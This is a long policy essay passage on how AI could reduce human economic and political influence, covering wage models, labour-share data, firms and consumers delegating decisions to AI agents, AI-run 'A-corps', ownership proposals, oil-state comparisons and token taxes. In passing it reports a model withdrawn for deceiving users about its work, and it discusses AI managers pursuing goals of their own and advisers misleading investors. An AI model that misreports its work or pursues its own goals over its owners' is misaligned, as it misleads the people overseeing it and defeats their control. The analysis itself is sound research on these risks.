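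Limited electricity could delay parity further. Parity at the low estimate takes about 1.8 billion H100-equivalents, which would need about 2,800 gigawatts at the efficiency of Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that leading chips get about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Five years of such gains would cut the requirement to around 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. At the end of 2025, all AI data centres had a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts.

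### Why other models predict that wages collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a more pessimistic result about wages. In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, people never run out of work, and wages may rise forever. If there is a most complex task and machines eventually become able to do it, wages can rise for a while but then collapse.

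Wages depend on how quickly tasks are automated and how quickly firms invest in machines. If people do ten kinds of task and machines take over five, workers crowd into the other five, which pushes wages down. But if firms build many machines for the automated tasks, the work that only people can do becomes more valuable, which pushes wages up. Wages can therefore fall even before full automation if AI takes over tasks faster than firms build up capital. Once every task is automated, people have no scarce labor left to sell.

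Restrepo's model produces a similar drop. In the version where algorithms limit automation, automating a skill's last task cuts its wage to the cost of the compute that replaces it. Total wages in his model never fall below their level before AGI, but they can fall below the peak they reach along the way, so part of the disagreement is about which point to compare against.

The rest of the disagreement comes from what workers need to produce anything. Restrepo starts from an economy without compute where workers need only their skills, so they could always go back to it. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers are productive partly because they work alongside capital. If they tried to go back, they would have to pay for machines and buildings that automated firms also want. Resources in fixed supply, such as land, make wages fall further. Korinek and Suh's assumption seems more realistic, since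 few people today could earn their current wage without equipment that someone else owns.

Epoch AI has built a simulator, *GATE* (2025), that lets users vary some of these assumptions. In it, investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, some of which pays for more investment. More compute increases both the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers available for each task. The simulator also includes construction delays, energy limits, and an optional resource, such as land, whose supply is fixed.

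Users can assume either that everyone whose task disappears moves smoothly to one of the remaining tasks, or that they all leave the workforce for good. Reality is likely to be between these extremes. The choice greatly affects wages, because workers who move compete with those already doing the remaining tasks.

*GATE* is less useful for questions about influence. It calculates what a benevolent planner would do to maximise the consumption of one representative household, so it can't represent a conflict between people who live on wages and people who own chips. It also uses a fixed list of tasks, so nobody can invent new jobs, and it doesn't distinguish manual tasks from mental ones.

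### Work that stays human

The main objection to these predictions is that some important work may never be automated. If so, labour's share of income could rise instead of fall. For example, in a restaurant where machines cook but diners insist on human waiters, cooking and serving might at first cost the same, so half the price of a meal goes to labour. If AI then makes the cooking almost free, nearly the whole price goes to the waiter's wage.

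Restrepo's result would fail if there were even one kind of bottleneck work that compute could never do. Growth would then depend on the people who did that work, and they could charge more and more for it.

Restrepo replies, first, that enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His second reply is that if such systems cost too much to be practical, people may keep the work, but the cost of the systems still limits people's wages.

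The first reply works well when people care about the result, as with medical treatment, but less well when they care who does the job. Adding chips can't turn a chess computer into a human champion, and some people will want a human priest or jury for a similar reason. For work like this, α is infinite and the model's first assumption is false.

How much that would help depends on how much people spend on such work as they get richer. In the example from the first section, total income grew from 100 to 20,000 while human income only doubled to 200. If people spent 5% of the new total on services that only humans can provide, those services alone would bring in 1,000. The labour share would be low but would not tend to zero.

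However, this requires people to have income to spend. An automated mining company would have no reason to hire a human priest. If most of the 20,000 belonged to firms that reinvested everything, demand for human company might not grow. Jobs of this kind can therefore preserve people's influence only if people already have a large claim on the income from compute.

Bottlenecks can also slow automation without preventing it. Clinical trials, planning permission and retraining all take time. These delays would give people more years at high wages and might give governments time to prepare, but they wouldn't change the long-run outcome in the models.

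### What the US figures show so far

*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year since 1929 with a labour share below half.

Productivity figures don't fit very well with the idea that this is the start of the process Restrepo describes. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the economy should produce more for each hour people work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1% over the year, at the low end of the range for the past two years.

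AI is also still a small part of the economy. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that investment in AI data centres, chips and networking was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in computing infrastructure of all kinds was about 1.5%, twice its 2015 to 2022 average. The AI figure is approximate because it counts all spending on computers above the earlier trend as AI spending. It also measures what companies pay to build the infrastructure, including builders' wages, not the income the chips later generate.

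Official statistics may miss some of the effect. According to Epoch AI, they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States, which has lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. The missing income is probably mostly profit, so including it would slightly lower the measured labour share. Adding 0.3% to total income would reduce a share of 49.6% by less than 0.2 percentage points.

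Besides, the US labour share had been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT came out, and economists have several explanations for that:

- Cheaper machines and software led firms to use more capital and less labour. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, attribute about half of the worldwide fall to this.
- Firms moved labour-intensive production abroad, which Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) consider a leading explanation in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*. They also trace about a third of the fall in the official measure to the way statisticians estimate the earnings of self-employed people.
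- Sales shifted to very profitable firms that employ few people for their size. This is the explanation that Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) defend in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*.
- Unions became weaker, so workers got a smaller part of the profits.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the first is itself a form of automation. The third is especially relevant now because Nvidia makes enormous profits with a small workforce, so its growth lowers the national labour share even if AI has replaced nobody. The AI boom could therefore be lowering the labour share through chip sales and cloud profits, while automation has barely begun to affect it.

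Economists would need to look inside firms to tell these explanations apart. If AI is replacing workers, the labour share should fall within the firms that use AI most, and their output per hour should rise. If the cause is superstar firms, the labour share can stay the same within most firms while the national figure falls. So far, the US data are compatible with an early effect of automation but provide little evidence for one.

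### Who receives the income

When economists say that income goes to compute, they mean it goes to the owners of compute. When a customer pays for a Claude subscription, some of the money goes to Anthropic's staff, but a lot of it goes to the companies that supply the computing. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time make up 54 to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it has a breakdown.

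Anthropic rents most of its computing power. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another. Part of the subscription may therefore go to xAI's shareholders, who are people, or funds and companies that people ultimately own.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Many workers own small stakes in these companies through their pensions, but workers without savings own none.

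Societies with the same low labour share can therefore be very different. In the earlier example with 100 workers, the owners of compute receive $997,000 of the $1 million the economy produces each hour. If the workers own equal shares of the chips, each gets $9,970 an hour on top of a $30 wage. If one person owns all the chips, the other 99 get only the $30. The labour share is 0.3% in both cases, and a strike would have little effect in either. The workers with equal shares might still have a great deal of influence if they could decide what their chips were used for.

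## How decisions and ownership could pass to AI systems

Models of income and wages show who receives money, but not who decides how to use it. A woman who lives on a trust fund may be rich even though a trustee chooses her investments. Similarly, even if compute made its human owners rich, AI systems would gain influence over the economy only if people handed them decisions about money, and perhaps ownership as well.

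### From advice to ownership

Following advice is the least noticeable way to hand over decisions. Suppose an investor has accepted an AI system's last 500 recommendations. Legally, she still makes every decision, but studying the system would be a better way to predict her next investment than asking her. Her remaining influence depends on whether she would notice and refuse a bad recommendation.

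She might next give the system an account and a spending limit, so that it can buy and sell without asking her. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to let AI systems make more of their decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. The system could also manage other agents. If it starts ten agents to study ten industries and passes on only the findings it selects, AI systems make most of the choices without instructions from a person.

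Legal ownership by AI would be a much bigger change, but practical ownership could come without it. For example, a company's human shareholders might stop reading its reports while an AI manager reinvests every dollar the company earns. The shareholders could still take the money out, but until one of them does, the company runs much as it would if it owned itself.

### Why firms would hand over decisions

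Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures on firms to adopt AI, the most obvious being competition. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments and supply chains, so a firm that insists on strict human oversight would fall behind. Paul Cheek of MIT makes a similar argument to businesses in his book *No One Works Here*. According to MIT Sloan's *Future of Work*, he says companies lose ground when they keep people involved in decisions that AI makes more efficiently.

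The ease of copying AI systems adds to this pressure. Once an AI system does one branch's purchasing well, the company can use it in a thousand branches for the price of the compute, which makes companies that do this attractive to investors. Growth in computing power matters most directly through this copying.

Gaps in regulation make AI even cheaper. Employers have to follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, but few equivalent costs apply to AI systems. Governments could narrow this gap by taxing AI revenue or requiring human oversight. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues discuss both measures but warn that firms may get around them.

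The fourth pressure comes from expectations. A bank that thinks AI will assess its loans in five years has little reason to train junior analysts now, and students have little reason to learn the job. Five years later there may be too few analysts to do the work, and the bank would then need AI even if it performed worse than expected.

### When reviewing every decision pays

An example shows how strong the competitive pressure is and what can reverse it. Two online retailers each use AI to make 10,000 refund decisions a month, and the AI gets 2% of them wrong. At the first retailer, a person reviews every decision, which costs $5 per decision, and catches half of the mistakes. The second retailer doesn't review any decisions.

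If the average mistake costs $100, the second retailer loses $20,000 a month. The first loses $10,000 to mistakes but pays $50,000 for reviews, so its total cost is $40,000 higher. It also answers customers more slowly. Over time it would probably shrink or stop reviewing.

Reviews pay for themselves if

p × c × L > r

where p is the share of decisions that are wrong, c is the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, L is what a mistake costs the firm, and r is the cost of a review. For these retailers, the average mistake would have to cost more than $500.

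Costly errors can therefore reverse the result. Suppose the two firms are lenders and each mistake costs $2,000. The firm without reviews loses $400,000 a month, while the one with reviews spends $250,000, including the cost of the reviews.

Liability matters because L includes only what the firm pays. If a wrong decision costs the lender $100 and the applicant $1,900, and applicants can't sue, the lender has no reason to review decisions, even though reviews would save lenders and applicants a combined $150,000 a month. A court that makes the lender pay compensation gives it a reason to review. A law requiring every lender to review has a similar effect, because competitors under the same law can't save money by skipping reviews. Liability works less well for rare disasters, because a company with $1 million in assets can't pay $50 million in compensation and may ignore most of the risk.

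Reviews become harder to justify as AI improves. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the average mistake has to cost $5,000 for reviews to be worth the money. Reviewers may also pay less attention when they rarely find mistakes. EconoTimes reports that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in August 2026 that repeated requests to approve an agent's actions may make users less careful. If reviewers caught only 10% of these rarer mistakes, the average mistake would have to cost $25,000 to justify reviews.

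Human review may sometimes even make AI work worse. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Yale with more than 500 professionals. Stronger AI models produced better work, but the advantage disappeared once people reviewed it, because they often edited good output back towards the average. This account is second-hand. It also concerns the general quality of work, so reviewers might still help catch dangerous mistakes.

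Most firms can review a sample of decisions instead of all or none of them. Checking one decision in twenty would cut the retailer's average review cost from $5 per decision to 25 cents. To keep reviewers alert, managers can plant random errors and see whether employees notice them, as *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study of how companies use AI, suggests. Competition may therefore lead to a system in which people write the rules, check samples and decide the most expensive cases. They would keep a lot of influence, provided they could still change the rules when a sample looked bad.

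### What workers hand over now

In July 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed employed US adults about ten common tasks, and 20% said AI had taken over work from a coworker or contractor. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that respondents most often handed over data analysis (7.1%), followed by reading work documents (5.7%). Ipsos (2026) gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points for the full sample.

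The 20% counts everyone for whom AI now does all or nearly all of at least one such task, so it is a poor measure of how much work has moved to AI. AI usually does only part of a task. Even in software design, where use is highest, only 10% of workers who do the task say AI does all or nearly all of it, and the share is below 7% for every other task.

In the survey, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or mostly redid only 5%. They left only 6% completely unchanged, so in most cases somebody at least looked at the result rather than following the AI automatically. The survey doesn't show whether they checked the substance or just fixed the wording.

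Workers seem to save time more often when they hand over more of a task to AI. They reported savings on 53% of tasks where AI did most or all of the work, compared with 37% where it only helped. About one in six tasks now takes longer than before. The higher rate of savings gives employers some reason to delegate more, though workers may simply be handing over the tasks that AI already does well.

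Between 2023 and 2025, researchers for the MIT study interviewed executives, managers and employees at more than 20 firms in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, according to Murray's *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*. Where the firms used AI, professional and technical workers increasingly supervised a process instead of carrying it out themselves.

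*Humans in the Loop* compares supervising AI with older jobs supervising machines. Nuclear power station operators have interesting, well-paid work, while people who watch over factory equipment often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Supervising AI could resemble either kind of job. A lawyer who investigates why a system misread a contract uses her expertise, whereas a clerk who approves hundreds of summaries a day may stop reading them.

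Workers' incentives are one reason decisions could pass to AI systems. Armstrong and Shah point out that AI lets workers produce documents that look impressive but contain errors, or that the workers don't understand. Colleagues then act on these documents because they trust the sender, and nobody may ever trace a mistake to its source. An AI system can therefore affect a company's decisions without the company ever deciding to delegate anything to it.

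The study also found that firms differed a lot in how they used AI, and that employees had considerable freedom to decide how to use it. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that competition forces every firm to make the same choices, because the companies were not a random sample and the interviews ended before today's agents came out. It may also take years for competition to drive out firms that choose badly.

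### Agents that spend their users' money

Consumers have also started to delegate to AI. Meta launched Muse, a free personal agent, in September 2026, and says it can fill out forms and negotiate on a user's behalf (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Within six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that a quarter of them use it daily, mostly for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200.

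OpenAI's Dots are similar agents inside ChatGPT. Each has its own cloud computer, so it can keep working on an ongoing task, such as looking for apartments within a budget, while the user does something else. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's policy and asks permission to request a refund. When the journalist Casey Newton tested a Dot, it turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

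Users still have to approve everything that a Dot buys. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that hides card details from the agent and requires a security check, such as a fingerprint scan, for every purchase. This prevents a Dot from emptying someone's account, but it gives the user only a veto. If an agent compares 200 mattresses and proposes one, the user decides whether to buy it, but the agent has already ruled out the other 199. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI also wants users to delegate more over time.

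Cheaper computing has already increased the number of people who can delegate in this way. Dots use so much compute that OpenAI at first offered them on personal accounts only to subscribers who paid $100 a month. In December it extended them to the $20 plan, after making its models more efficient and starting to send some tasks to cheaper ones. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of the new models costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks.

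Distrust slows the transfer of decisions to AI systems. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, and some retailers ban AI agents from their sites. Developers also have reason to be careful, because an agent that lies about its work is of little use to people who want to stop checking it. In September, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done.

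So far, the companies behind these agents seem to gain more influence than the agents do. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. Osmonbekov notes that Muse also gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let customers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents. Many people might then never see a shop's website.

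Agents could also make consumers more powerful. Most boycotts fade because people forget about them or can't tell which brands a company owns. A user could tell an agent once to avoid a company they are boycotting, and the agent could then check every purchase. This depends on the agent following its user's wishes when they conflict with the interests of the company that runs the agent.

### Companies that AI systems run

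These agents act for a person who has an account and a name. *How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, examines what happens when nobody can tell which AI took an action. In its opening example, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these agents used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can find out which one decided to use the network.

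The proposed solution is the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents. One agent might read emails but not send money, and another could approve purchases up to $100. A public register would list each A-corp's owners and permissions, so a bank could check an agent's authority in milliseconds.

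Existing law allows only part of this. Delaware, where many US companies register, requires directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make decisions through software. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps whenever they take significant actions in public.

The register would connect each action to a human owner, but the proposal also aims to let the law influence AI systems directly. Agents need money and compute for almost any goal, so the threat of a fine would give an A-corp's managers a reason to obey the law. They would also have a reason to share control only with agents with the same goals. A-corps that chose those agents badly would run out of money, and the survivors would each pursue fairly consistent goals.

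Those goals would generally be the AI managers' own, which may differ from the owner's. An owner who disliked the managers' goals could take all the money out as dividends and close the company. But if the company did well, the owner might prefer to let the managers use some of its assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary.

One objection to A-corps is that they would speed up human disempowerment. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that without A-corps, the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. A government could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it has a good record.

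The reply is more convincing about income than about control. Taxes can make people richer without giving them any say over what A-corps do, and the other remedies assume that voters can still get such laws passed. Competition could also favour the A-corps whose owners interfere least. Suppose two of them each start with $1 million and earn 20% a year. One pays out half its profit and the other reinvests everything. After 20 years, the first has about $6.7 million and the second about $38 million. The second owner is richer on paper, but an AI manager has controlled all of that company's profit throughout.

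AI systems could still gain control of resources without A-corps, for example through a human director who signs whatever they recommend. A register would at least let a government see how much AI-run companies own and who could shut them down.

### Spreading ownership among people

If humans own the companies that AI systems run, the number of owners matters. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders the main proposals for sharing wealth by how much control over capital they give people, from least to most.

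| Proposal | What people receive | How they could influence the use of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | They couldn't |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | By electing politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the government owns | By electing politicians who also vote those shares |
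| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | By voting as shareholders, if the shares carry votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines and buildings, with a device to control them | By redirecting or switching off their own machines |

The order is not strict. A democratic government that used its large shareholding aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of small shareholders would have. Shares also have an advantage over taxes, because their owners keep their dividends and votes if a company moves abroad.

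Some of these ideas already have political support in the United States. Nolan (2026) reports in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that President Trump and progressive Democrats have both floated public ownership of AI. Stanford writes in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants every major AI company to put half its stock into a sovereign wealth fund.

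Advocates of giving people capital instead of cash worry that a basic income would depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs its citizens' work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't value, especially the elderly. People could also use a basic income to buy shares themselves. But many might save too little, and buyers tend to ignore that their shares also help protect everyone else from a small group owning everything.

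Trammell and Ho include kill switches partly to show what the strongest form of control would look like. The switches would restore something like the power to strike. In the earlier example with 100 workers and 99,700 units of compute, a strike by half the workers reduces output by 0.15%. If the same workers owned equal shares of the compute and half of them switched theirs off, output would fall by about 50%. Like strikers, they would lose their own income while the machines were off. A government might well forbid them to switch off anything important.

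Ordinary shares protect control less well. A citizen with shares in hundreds of companies couldn't study every vote and would probably ask an AI agent how to vote. If AI managers also wrote the companies' reports, she would depend on AI for both the facts and the advice. Christiano's investors, whose advisers deceive them about what their money has achieved, are in a similar position. Many shareholders today let fund managers vote for them, but they still have some power because they can move their money to another fund and courts can punish managers who cheat them.

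Shareholders' main threat against a bad manager is dismissal, which works because the next manager may act differently. If most AI managers ran on copies of the same few models, the replacement might make almost the same decisions. Owners would keep more control if they could choose among systems from different developers, or if enough people still knew how to run the company.

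## How states could come to need their citizens less

Taxing AI-run companies, or giving every citizen a stake in them, requires a government that wants to do it. Governments now need people to pay taxes, staff the army and the ministries, and obey the law voluntarily. Even a dictator needs people to work for the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would still want to adopt such policies once they no longer needed people in these ways.

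Kulveit and colleagues suspect that governments' dependence on their citizens does more than elections to keep them responsive. They draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they needed their citizens' money, work and military service. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, which had to invest in education under authoritarian rule and became democracies within about two generations. AI could provide much of what states now need from their citizens.

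### Taxes, soldiers, officials and judges

Roughly 85% of US federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, according to Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI*. Some of that is tax on investments, but most of it depends on people having jobs.

Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, warn that AI may erode both of the main things that governments tax, which are income from work and what people buy. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce their formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

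highest labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the government can raise at most 40% of GDP from workers when the labour share is 50%, and 9.5% when it is 10%. In the earlier example of 100 workers, where the labour share is 0.3%, it can raise only 0.3%. The government would then need another source of revenue, and once it had one, its workers' health and skills would hardly affect the budget. Taxpayers would lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to earn less, leave or refuse to pay.

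A government also needs people willing to use force for it. It can't treat soldiers or their families too badly, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu against protesters, and he fled the capital the same day. AI could watch many more people than human police can, and autonomous weapons could replace some soldiers.

Copies of one model would also tend to react to an order in the same way. A general who fears that one regiment in ten might refuse to fire has to be careful, but could test the model and know in advance whether its copies would obey. If they would, influence passes from soldiers to whoever gives the orders. If the developer has trained the model to refuse some orders, the developer gets the veto that soldiers used to have.

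Officials can also limit what a state does, though less visibly. A clerk can overlook a missed deadline, and a tax inspector who receives an illegal order can resign or tell a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to like AI administrators partly because they don't take bribes, build a following or object on moral grounds. Citizens would welcome less bribery, but they would also lose officials who can make exceptions for them or refuse to act against their conscience.

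A ruler who needs 1,000 loyal officials instead of 100,000 has far fewer people to please, even if AI never replaces officials completely. Complete replacement may never happen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, argues that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy.

AI systems themselves could gain influence over lawmaking if politicians rely on them to draft bills, because the drafts could contain provisions that no human chose. Laws could also become so complex that citizens can't follow them without AI. Someone with a good AI lawyer might know her rights better than most people do today, but she would have to rely on the AI's explanation of them.

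### What oil does to governments

No state has yet replaced its citizens with AI, so the main evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) uses a definition from earlier work, in which foreigners pay the state directly and only a few people do the work that earns the money.

Ross compared 113 states using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East and for exporters of other minerals, but not for exporters of farm products. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its income goes to private owners.

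Ross tested several explanations. Governments with oil money can tax people less, so people may demand less say in government. They can buy support with public spending, or pay for stronger security forces. Growth based on oil may fail to bring the social changes that usually help democracy. He found at least limited support for each of these. The link between tax and representation, which matters most for the argument about AI, is disputed. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led to demands for democracy, though harsh taxes had led to revolts.

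Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the whole finding. Oil states might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history, so they collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time to see whether it became less democratic as its resource income rose. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight showed this pattern. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together.

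Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and argued that most of those two centuries reveal little about whether oil protects rulers. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, the effect should appear only after this shift, and it does. The table shows the chance that a country became a democracy in a given year.

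| Period | Oil income that counts as "with oil" | Countries without oil | Countries with oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | over $100 per person | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | over $100 per person | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1981–2002 | over $500 per person | 3.51% | 0.74% |

At the rates in the second row, a dictatorship without oil had about a 56% chance of becoming a democracy at some point in those 22 years, and one with oil had about a 29% chance.

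Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo's study of the 53 countries had no control group. Oil states became slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world changed much more. Lall later used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data and reached the same conclusion as Andersen and Ross.

The effect is not very large. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years, or by 4.7 points if the model places the break in 1984 instead of 1980. They think these figures are too low because the model includes democracies, which oil does not affect on average. They also can't prove that government control of oil caused the change, because they lack reliable data on when each state took over. Oil doesn't have the same effect everywhere, either. Thad Dunning,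 cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Kulveit and colleagues need. Money that doesn't come from citizens seems to help existing dictatorships survive, but it doesn't seem to turn democracies into dictatorships.

### Norway and Kuwait

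Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969. By 1995 its fuel exports were worth about 13% of GDP, by Ross's figures, yet its voters kept control of the money. The state saves most of it in a fund and, under a rule parliament adopted in 2001, tries to spend only about what the fund is expected to earn. It also still taxes its residents heavily, so it depends on their work.

Kuwait's fuel exports were worth 46% of GDP. Before oil, the ruling family relied on the country's merchants for revenue, which gave the merchants some power over the family. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. Kuwaitis pay no income tax on their wages, and the state gives them free health care and, very often, a job. Kuwait has also had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, with the power to question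 ministers and block laws. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Kuwait is probably the closest case to relative disempowerment, because its citizens are well off but have little means of making the emir reverse his decision to suspend parliament. But that parliament lasted, with interruptions, for 60 years after the state stopped needing its citizens' taxes. Formal rights may therefore survive for a long time after citizens lose their economic leverage, although they are easier to take away. Kuwait and Norway differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the contrast is due to Norway's older institutions.

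### How AI income differs from oil income

As with oil, a few people at a few sites can produce a great deal of income from AI. Most of that income now goes to private companies, as oil income did before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, the political danger begins when the state takes it over. Public ownership of AI companies, which some politicians favour as a way to share the wealth, could therefore make a government less dependent on its people. This might do little harm in a democracy as stable as Norway, but it could help a dictator stay in power.

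Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, which is somewhat reassuring because the country is already a democracy, and oil has no average effect on democracies. But an oil-rich ruler still needs human police and officials, who could mutiny. Capable AI, unlike oil, might replace them, so the experience of oil states may understate the problem.

AI is in some ways a less secure source of income for a ruler than oil. An oil state sells mostly to foreigners, whereas AI companies in a large economy sell much of their output at home and need customers who can pay. This gives the government a reason to keep its citizens solvent, at least until AI-run firms trade mainly with one another. Companies can also shift their AI profits to countries with low taxes, while an oil field has to stay where it is. And chips become outdated within years, so the state would depend on whoever supplies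 the next ones.

### Taxing tokens

Irwin and colleagues want researchers to work out how governments could tax the use of AI directly. Their token tax is a surcharge on the tokens a customer pays for. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that bills a customer $1,000 would owe the government $100. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would receive some of it. Smaller AI companies and services sold between businesses would be exempt.

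The main practical difficulty is counting the tokens, because only the AI company can see everything its model produces. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies that own the chips check the count in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount for that type of model. Norway uses a similar method to stop oil companies from understating their income.
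3. As a last resort, the AI company has to show auditors how its model produced the output.

Nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now only the most intrusive stage would work. A company that runs a free model on its own chips could avoid every stage. The United States might also retaliate, as it did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries could resist such retaliation by acting together.

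Two features of the tax would limit how much it raises. A firm that replaces its clerks with AI agents would apparently pay nothing, because the sale is between businesses, even though this is the kind of automation that shrinks the tax base. Revenue would also fall as prices fall. Irwin and colleagues prefer their tax to one on computing operations because the latter would collect less for the same work as models became more efficient. But their tax is a percentage of the bill, so it has the same problem whenever the savings reach customers. If the price of the same task falls 13-fold in a year, a $100 tax on it falls to less than $8.

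A bigger objection is that the tax might create the kind of state it is supposed to prevent. Irwin and colleagues themselves warn that governments which get most of their revenue from AI would lose their incentive to look after citizens, as rentier states do. They conclude that governments should pass such taxes early, while they still have that incentive. Acting early may help get the tax adopted, but it doesn't explain why a government would still spend the money on its people 30 years later.

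The tax's design partly addresses this danger, because a tax on what consumers buy raises nothing if they have no money. A government could make itself more dependent on its citizens by paying them the revenue in equal amounts and then taxing their incomes, so that it had to ask voters for the money it spent. The danger is also distant. If AI developers' revenues reached $1 trillion a year and all of it were taxable at 10%, governments worldwide would collect $100 billion a year, or about 2% of what the US federal government raises now.

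### Why local government might matter

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Roger Myerson (2026), who won the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics, raises a similar worry with a different argument. He divides jobs into two groups that the covid-19 pandemic made visible. "Networkers" could work from home because they mainly receive, process and send information, while "caretakers" had to go out because they look after things in a particular place.

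In the 19th century, motors replaced muscle power, and electric communication made mental work more useful. Large organisations then needed far more people to process information, and Myerson thinks the resulting educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can replace these information workers. Companies and government departments could then grow larger with fewer people directing them, and this concentration of power could undermine political institutions unless societies reinforce those institutions' local foundations.

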